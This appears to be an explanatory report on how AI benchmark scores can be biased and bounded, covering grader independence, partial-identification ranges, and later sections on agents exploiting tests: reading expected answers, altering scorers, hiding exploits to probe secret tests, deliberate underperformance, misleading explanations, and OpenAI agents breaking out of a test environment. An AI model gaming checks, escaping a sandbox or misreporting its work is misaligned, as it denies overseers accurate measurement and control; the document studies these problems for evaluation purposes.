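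The referees found errors that a grader who was hurried or not independent of the system could easily have missed. On problem 4, ChatGPT deduced its answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and the paper does not contain it. On problem 5, ChatGPT presented its argument as a complete proof but treated a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The organisers note in their summary that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the systems generally proved routine steps in meticulous detail and skimmed over the difficult ones.

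Systems that use the same model can share blind spots, as Problem 3 shows. The UCLA system and ChatGPT ran separately, but both used GPT-5.5 Pro. Both proofs relied on the same two kinds of lemma and cited sources that don't contain those lemmas. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. A second copy of the model might well have accepted either proof. The two systems also passed the same five problems, although UCLA's harness cost $4,799 and ChatGPT alone cost $117.

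Checking by other models may have helped ProofCouncil, which also used GPT-5.5 Pro. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes how an "advisory council" of models from three companies vetted or improved its answers. ProofCouncil passed problems 3 and 5, which ChatGPT alone did not. But it also used far more computing power, so we can't attribute all of its extra passes to more independent checking. The council still failed to catch false citations at the crucial step of problem 8.

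The blinding was also limited, because the editors knew which system had written each proof. They decided how many referees each proof needed and combined the reports into a final verdict. They published the reports and their reasons, so readers can check for favouritism. The referees didn't know which system they were grading, but they knew that every proof came from an AI. To detect a bias for or against AI work, the organisers would have had to mix in proofs by people.

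They also had no human competitors working under the same conditions. The title of Castelvecchi's article says that humans did better, but the organisers had chosen only problems that people had already solved, which guaranteed a perfect human score.

Finally, some outside parties had possible conflicts of interest. First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped fund the referees' research but did not pay the editors. One referee on problem 2 was evidently the mathematician whose earlier paper the systems had copied without credit. That gave him a reason to grade harshly, but also made him unusually likely to notice the copying.

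### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | Shared blind spots | Preference for own output | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the author's name | No effect | Removes the effect of the label, but style may still matter | Helps only if the grader can't guess the author |
| Using a judge from another company | Reduces them, but models may still share errors | Removes most of it | Depends on who chooses and pays the judge |
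| Using outside specialists | Removes most of those peculiar to AI models | Removes it | Removes the developer's, but specialists may have their own |
| Having outsiders run the test | No effect | No effect | Prevents undisclosed retries and help |
| Using a proof checker | Removes them from the checking of each step | Removes it | Removes it from the verdict, but not from the choice of what to publish |

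A company that can't afford to have specialists grade every attempt can have them grade a sample to measure how dependent its judge is on the agent being graded. The specialists could identify 100 failures by the company's agent and 100 equally difficult ones by an unrelated agent, and the company could compare how many of each the judge passes. If the judge passes 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, the difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 5.5, so it is too large to attribute to chance.

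Proof checkers remove the most dependence between grader and system, because whether a formal proof follows from the axioms doesn't depend on who wrote it. If OpenAI had translated its February proofs into Lean, the attempt at problem 2 would have failed unless the formal statement was wrong. People still have to check the formal statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Some problems can't be reduced to a formal statement that everyone would accept. Problem 9 in the second batch asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning a natural set of objects that the numbers count. Three systems gave three different correct answers, which the referees found more or less contrived. A proof checker could confirm that each formula gives the right numbers, but a mathematician has to decide whether it counts as a combinatorial interpretation.

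## Reading a result as an upper or lower bound

Outside specialists can correct the company's grading, but not its prompts, its leaks or its choice of what to publish. Some of these problems make a score too high and others too low. A reader who knows the direction of every remaining error can use the score as a bound without knowing how large the errors are.

### Which way each error points

| Source of error | Effect on the score | What can remove it |
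|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation, such as a poor harness or too little time | Lowers it | Serious work on the setup, using separate practice tasks |
| Strict grading, including wrong answer keys | Lowers it | Checking the attempts that the grader rejected |
| Technical faults | Lower it | Rerunning the affected attempts |
| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers it | Nothing dependable, though further training may help |
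| Contamination | Raises it | Fresh tasks, or reruns with the leak blocked |
| False passes | Raise it | Checking the attempts that the grader accepted |
| Exploits of the test environment | Raise it | Reading transcripts and closing the loopholes |
| Undisclosed human help | Raises it | Having outsiders run the system |
| Selective reporting | Raises it | Deciding in advance which attempts count |
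| Sampling error | Either way | More tasks and more attempts |

A score is a lower bound only if none of the errors that raise it remain, and an upper bound only if none of the errors that lower it remain. If both kinds remain, it is neither, because the score alone doesn't show which kind had the larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, leaked fixes raised scores while faulty tests lowered them, so the record score of 80.9% could have been above or below what that model would have scored on sound tasks it had never seen.

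Correcting only some of the errors in a result can turn it into a bound. Suppose the company's engineers read every rejected attempt and restore the ones that the grader wrongly failed, but never check the passes. They have removed grading errors that lowered the score but left those that raised it. The new figure is an upper bound on how often the agent succeeds in this setup, although the company will probably report it as a corrected estimate.

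Whether a score is an upper or lower bound also depends on what the reader wants to estimate. A weak harness is a source of error when estimating the model's best performance, but not when estimating how often a product that uses that harness will succeed. The same score can therefore be an upper bound on the product's success rate without being either an upper or lower bound on the model's ability.

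Upper bounds on ability are the hardest to get, because nobody can try every setup. Evaluators who need one usually rely on evidence from outside the test. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR mainly tried to put an upper bound on the risks from further development. It did so by extrapolating the trend in capabilities, which works only if the trend doesn't suddenly change.

Another approach is to find tasks so hard that failing them is informative. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that such tasks become more expensive to create as models improve. GPQA's cost of about $100,000 shocked many academics in 2024. The same essay describes a cruder method, in which researchers gave their opinion that Claude could not fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

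### Reporting a range

When errors of both kinds remain, an evaluator can still report the range of success rates that fits the data. Economists call this partial identification. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes it, the researcher fixes a set of assumptions and finds every value of the unknown quantity that could have produced the observed data. Researchers usually start with the data alone, then add assumptions one at a time and report how much each one narrows the range. Readers can then use the narrowest range whose assumptions they accept.

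Charles Manski began developing this approach systematically in 1989. In 1995, he and Joel Horowitz worked out what a researcher can still learn when some records are wrong and nobody knows which ones. Suppose a grader passes 80% of attempts and at most 20% of its verdicts are wrong. The true success rate could be as low as 60%, if 20% of the verdicts are false passes, or as high as 100%, if 20% are wrong rejections.

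If the grader never rejects a true success, the rate can't be above 80%, which halves the range to 60% to 80%. Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, call this assumption "unidirectional errors" and the limit on the share of wrong grades "bounded error proportion". They give a general way to compute the range under many combinations of assumptions, and argue that bounds based on assumptions one can justify are better than an exact answer based on dubious ones.

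Some assumptions that sound useful don't tighten the bounds on a success rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies AI judges whose errors may depend on each other in any way. A judge that ignores the work and passes 80% of attempts at random would produce the same pattern of verdicts whether the true success rate was 0% or 100%. Using new prompts or adding more judges can't rule out the possibility that the verdicts are random in this way. Assuming that judges pass successes at least as often as failures doesn't help either, because the random judge also meets that condition.

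They also prove that more data can't help. If such a judge remains possible, any method that always gives an interval and whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time must answer "0% to 100%" for that judge's verdicts at least 90% of the time.

A measurement from outside breaks the deadlock. If experts establish that the judge passes at most a share α of failures, then the observed pass rate p can't exceed θ + (1 − θ)α, where θ is the true success rate. Rearranging gives

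θ ≥ (p − α)/(1 − α).

This holds even if the judge shares the agent's blind spots, provided that the experts measured α on this agent's failures.

Evaluators with several judges can use a similar bound. Suppose two particular judges both pass 60% of attempts, and at least 95% of those attempts are real successes. The success rate is then at least 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. The evaluator has to record which judge gave each verdict, because two passes from reliable judges are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied this to three models that labelled toxic text, tracking which model gave each label made the range between the bounds about half as wide as when they only counted votes.

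### Eighty passes out of a hundred

Suppose the company's agent attempts a benchmark of 100 tasks once each and passes 80. The answers to 20 of those 80 tasks may have leaked. Experts have established that the grader accepts at most 10% of failed attempts and never rejects a successful one. The company wants to know how often the agent would succeed on such tasks in the same setup if no answers had leaked.

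At best, the agent would have solved the 20 suspect tasks anyway, and every pass was real. The success rate is then 80%.

At worst, it would have failed all 20. That leaves 60 passes on the other 80 tasks, or 75%, and some of those may be false. The formula gives

(0.75 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 72%

for the 80 tasks, which is about 58 successes. As a check, 58 successes leave 22 failures, and a tenth of those adds the two false passes that bring the total to 60. Out of all 100 tasks, the success rate is 58%.

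So the range is 58% to 80%, and nothing in the data makes the middle more likely than the ends. The grader correction formula, with a false-pass rate of exactly 10%, would have given a single figure of 78% without accounting for the leak, and an Anti-Hack score would have given 60% without accounting for the false passes.

Adding the assumptions one at a time shows what each contributes.

| Assumptions | Range for the success rate |
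|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% |
| The grader never rejects a success, and leaks never hurt | 0% to 80% |
| Also, the grader passes at most 10% of failures | 0% to 80% |
| Also, only the 20 suspect passes could have come from leaks | 58% to 80% |

The limit on false passes is useful only if there is also a limit on leaks. Even with an excellent grader, if every answer could have leaked, the agent might be unable to solve any of the tasks itself.

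The upper bound also depends on the grader never rejecting a true success. If the grader could reject up to 5% of true successes, the true rate could be as high as 0.80/0.95, or about 84%, so the observed 80% would no longer be an upper bound.

The calculation so far leaves out chance variation in the 100 results. At the upper end, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4.0 points, so the usual 95% margin is about 8 points. At the lower end, taking the 20 suspect tasks as given, the standard error is 4.3 points and the margin is also about 8. Including both margins widens the range to roughly 49% to 88%.

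Adding tasks would shrink these margins but would not change the 22-point gap between 58% and 80%. The next table assumes that larger benchmarks have the same shares of passes and suspect tasks.

| Tasks | Range with sampling error | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% to 88% | 39 points |
| 1,000 | 55% to 82% | 27 |
| 10,000 | 57% to 81% | 24 |
| No limit | 58% to 80% | 22 |

Repeating the same 100 tasks would shrink the margins even less.

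The company would do better to investigate the leak. Suppose it blocks the leak and reruns the 20 suspect tasks, and the agent passes 15 of them. The agent now has 75 clean passes out of 100. The upper end is 75%, the lower end is (0.75 − 0.10)/0.90, or 72%, and with sampling error the range is about 63% to 83%. Those 20 reruns narrow the range more than 9,900 extra tasks would have. Most of the remaining uncertainty is sampling error, so adding tasks is now worthwhile.

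Better grading would have narrowed the range much less. With a perfect grader and the leak unresolved, the range would be 60% to 80% before accounting for sampling error, only two points narrower.

A wide range can still settle a decision. A customer who needs an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can reject this one, because even the top of the range, 88%, is too low. A customer who needs 70% can't decide yet, and should ask about the leak before asking for more runs.

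### One pass

The same reasoning applies to the company's single reproduced paper. But with only one result, a range for the success rate would include almost every possible value, so it is more useful to ask how much the pass should change a reader's mind.

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent can reproduce papers of this kind, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise it never succeeds. There is a 10% chance that the answer leaked, which guarantees a pass, and a separate 10% chance that the grader would pass any submission.

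An agent without the ability passes if there is a leak or a grading error:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

An able agent fails only if it is unlucky and neither error rescues it:

1 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 83.8% chance of a pass.

After one pass, the probability that the agent is able is

(0.30 × 0.838)/(0.30 × 0.838 + 0.70 × 0.19) = 65%.

After this pass, the agent probably has the ability, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that it doesn't. One pass would have proved the ability if leaks and false passes were impossible. Because they are possible, a pass is only 4.4 times as likely if the agent has the ability as if it doesn't.

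Suppose the company runs the agent again on the same paper with the same judge, and it passes again. If there was a leak, it is still there, and the judge will repeat any mistake. An agent without the ability therefore passes both times with the same 19% probability as before. An able agent passes both times with probability

0.19 + 0.81 × 0.8² = 71%,

and the probability of ability becomes 62%. The extra pass has slightly *weakened* the case. An able agent fails one time in five, while a leaked answer works every time, so an unbroken run of passes begins to look like a leak. After ten straight passes the probability is only 38%.

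That fall depends on the assumption that able agents succeed 80% of the time. If they never failed, the probability would be 69% after one pass and would stay there after any number of further passes. With the 80% rate, failing the second attempt would be stronger evidence of ability than passing it, because a failure would rule out both errors and leave real ability as the only explanation for the first pass.

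If the company instead uses a new paper and a grader with unrelated errors, each still has its own 10% chance of going wrong.

| What happens next | Probability that the agent is able |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 65% |
| Another pass with the same paper and the same judge | 62% |
| Another pass with the same paper but an independent grader | 73% |
| Another pass with a new paper but the same judge's mistakes | 73% |
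| Another pass with a new paper and an independent grader | 89% |

Changing both is worth much more than changing either one, because a single shared error is enough to explain both passes.

One pass would move a reader who began at 10% to 33%, and one who began at 50% to 82%. If a reader began at 30% but thinks the chances of a leak and a false pass could each be anywhere from 5% to 30%, one pass would put them somewhere between 43% and 78%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 65%, unless somebody has measured the error rates.

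If the announced pass was the best result from ten different papers, the probability that the agent has the ability would rise only from 30% to 33%, because an agent without the ability would still pass at least one of them 88% of the time.

### When the system exploits the test

Systems usually come across leaks by chance, but agents can also create false passes by attacking the test, for example by reading files that hold the expected answer or changing the program that keeps the score. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, though neither term implies that the model meant to deceive anyone.

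Cheating is widespread, but its rate varies greatly between models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests took shortcuts or forbidden actions, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates for newer models across 25 scenarios. They ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If models cheated at those rates on an ordinary benchmark, how an evaluator scored cheating could change Astra's score by less than one point and Gemini's by more than 60.

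In the most extreme case so far, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A pass obtained that way would not be evidence that the agents could do the intended task, but the break-in was evidence of impressive hacking ability.

Evaluators mostly deal with cheating by reading transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews them by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and reports that to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its results. However, reviewers can't count cheating they miss. AISI also warns that more capable models may cheat in ways nobody foresaw, or hide it better. Undetected cheating may therefore inflate scores more as models become more capable.

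A transcript can mislead even a careful reader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined attempts by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to have a bug, but on closer inspection, the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had described. A hasty reviewer would have overturned correct verdicts and raised the score.

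The amount of cheating also depends on how evaluators word the task. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut this to 7%. The same line only reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. These are quick experiments in one artificial setting, but they suggest that a low cheating rate in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use.

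### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary in June. Cheating affected the result so much that METR reported three figures and endorsed none of them.

METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They run the model six times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

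METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, staff look for more, and several people review the flagged ones before deciding the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

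| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of scoring rule changes the answer by a factor of more than 20. At 40 hours a week, 11.3 hours is a day and a half of work, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks, and 11,400 hours, the top of the middle interval, is more than five years.

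Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model would have failed every time if cheating had been impossible. This is too harsh, because a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time. In partial identification terms, 11.3 and 270 hours are roughly the lower and upper bounds, and the data can't narrow the range further.

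Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that cheating was unrelated to how the model would otherwise have done, which is hard to believe if models cheat more when they are stuck. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most useful for estimating where the curve crosses 50%, which is why the interval is so wide.

Two of the three figures are also far above the range the tasks can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks used for the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Even with the larger task set used for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so a figure of 270 hours depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

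Task difficulty may not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

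A reader can take the 11.3 hours, or the 5 hours at the bottom of its interval, as a lower bound only if METR caught all the cheating that mattered and the human times were right. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew less about each task than someone doing it as part of their job. That would make horizons too long as well. On the other hand, METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

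So the unit of measurement has errors in both directions, even for a model that never cheats. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 11.3-hour horizon anywhere from 5 to 26 hours. Ordinary uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

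There is also evidence that time horizons can understate what agents do on suitable projects. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would suggest. The tasks were very well specified, so the results don't show that the horizons were wrong for software work in general.

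In assessing risk, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this upper bound on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI, which developed the model, supplied part of the evidence for it.

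OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's summary before publication. The informal agreement was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

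METR published its next broad update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on November 20, 2026. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the paper reports results for public models with robustness checks and diagnostics of the time horizon. The most useful check on cheating for any time horizon is to score the flagged attempts both as failures and as successes. The scoring rule hardly matters if the two horizons are close, but for GPT-5.6 Sol they were more than 250 hours apart.
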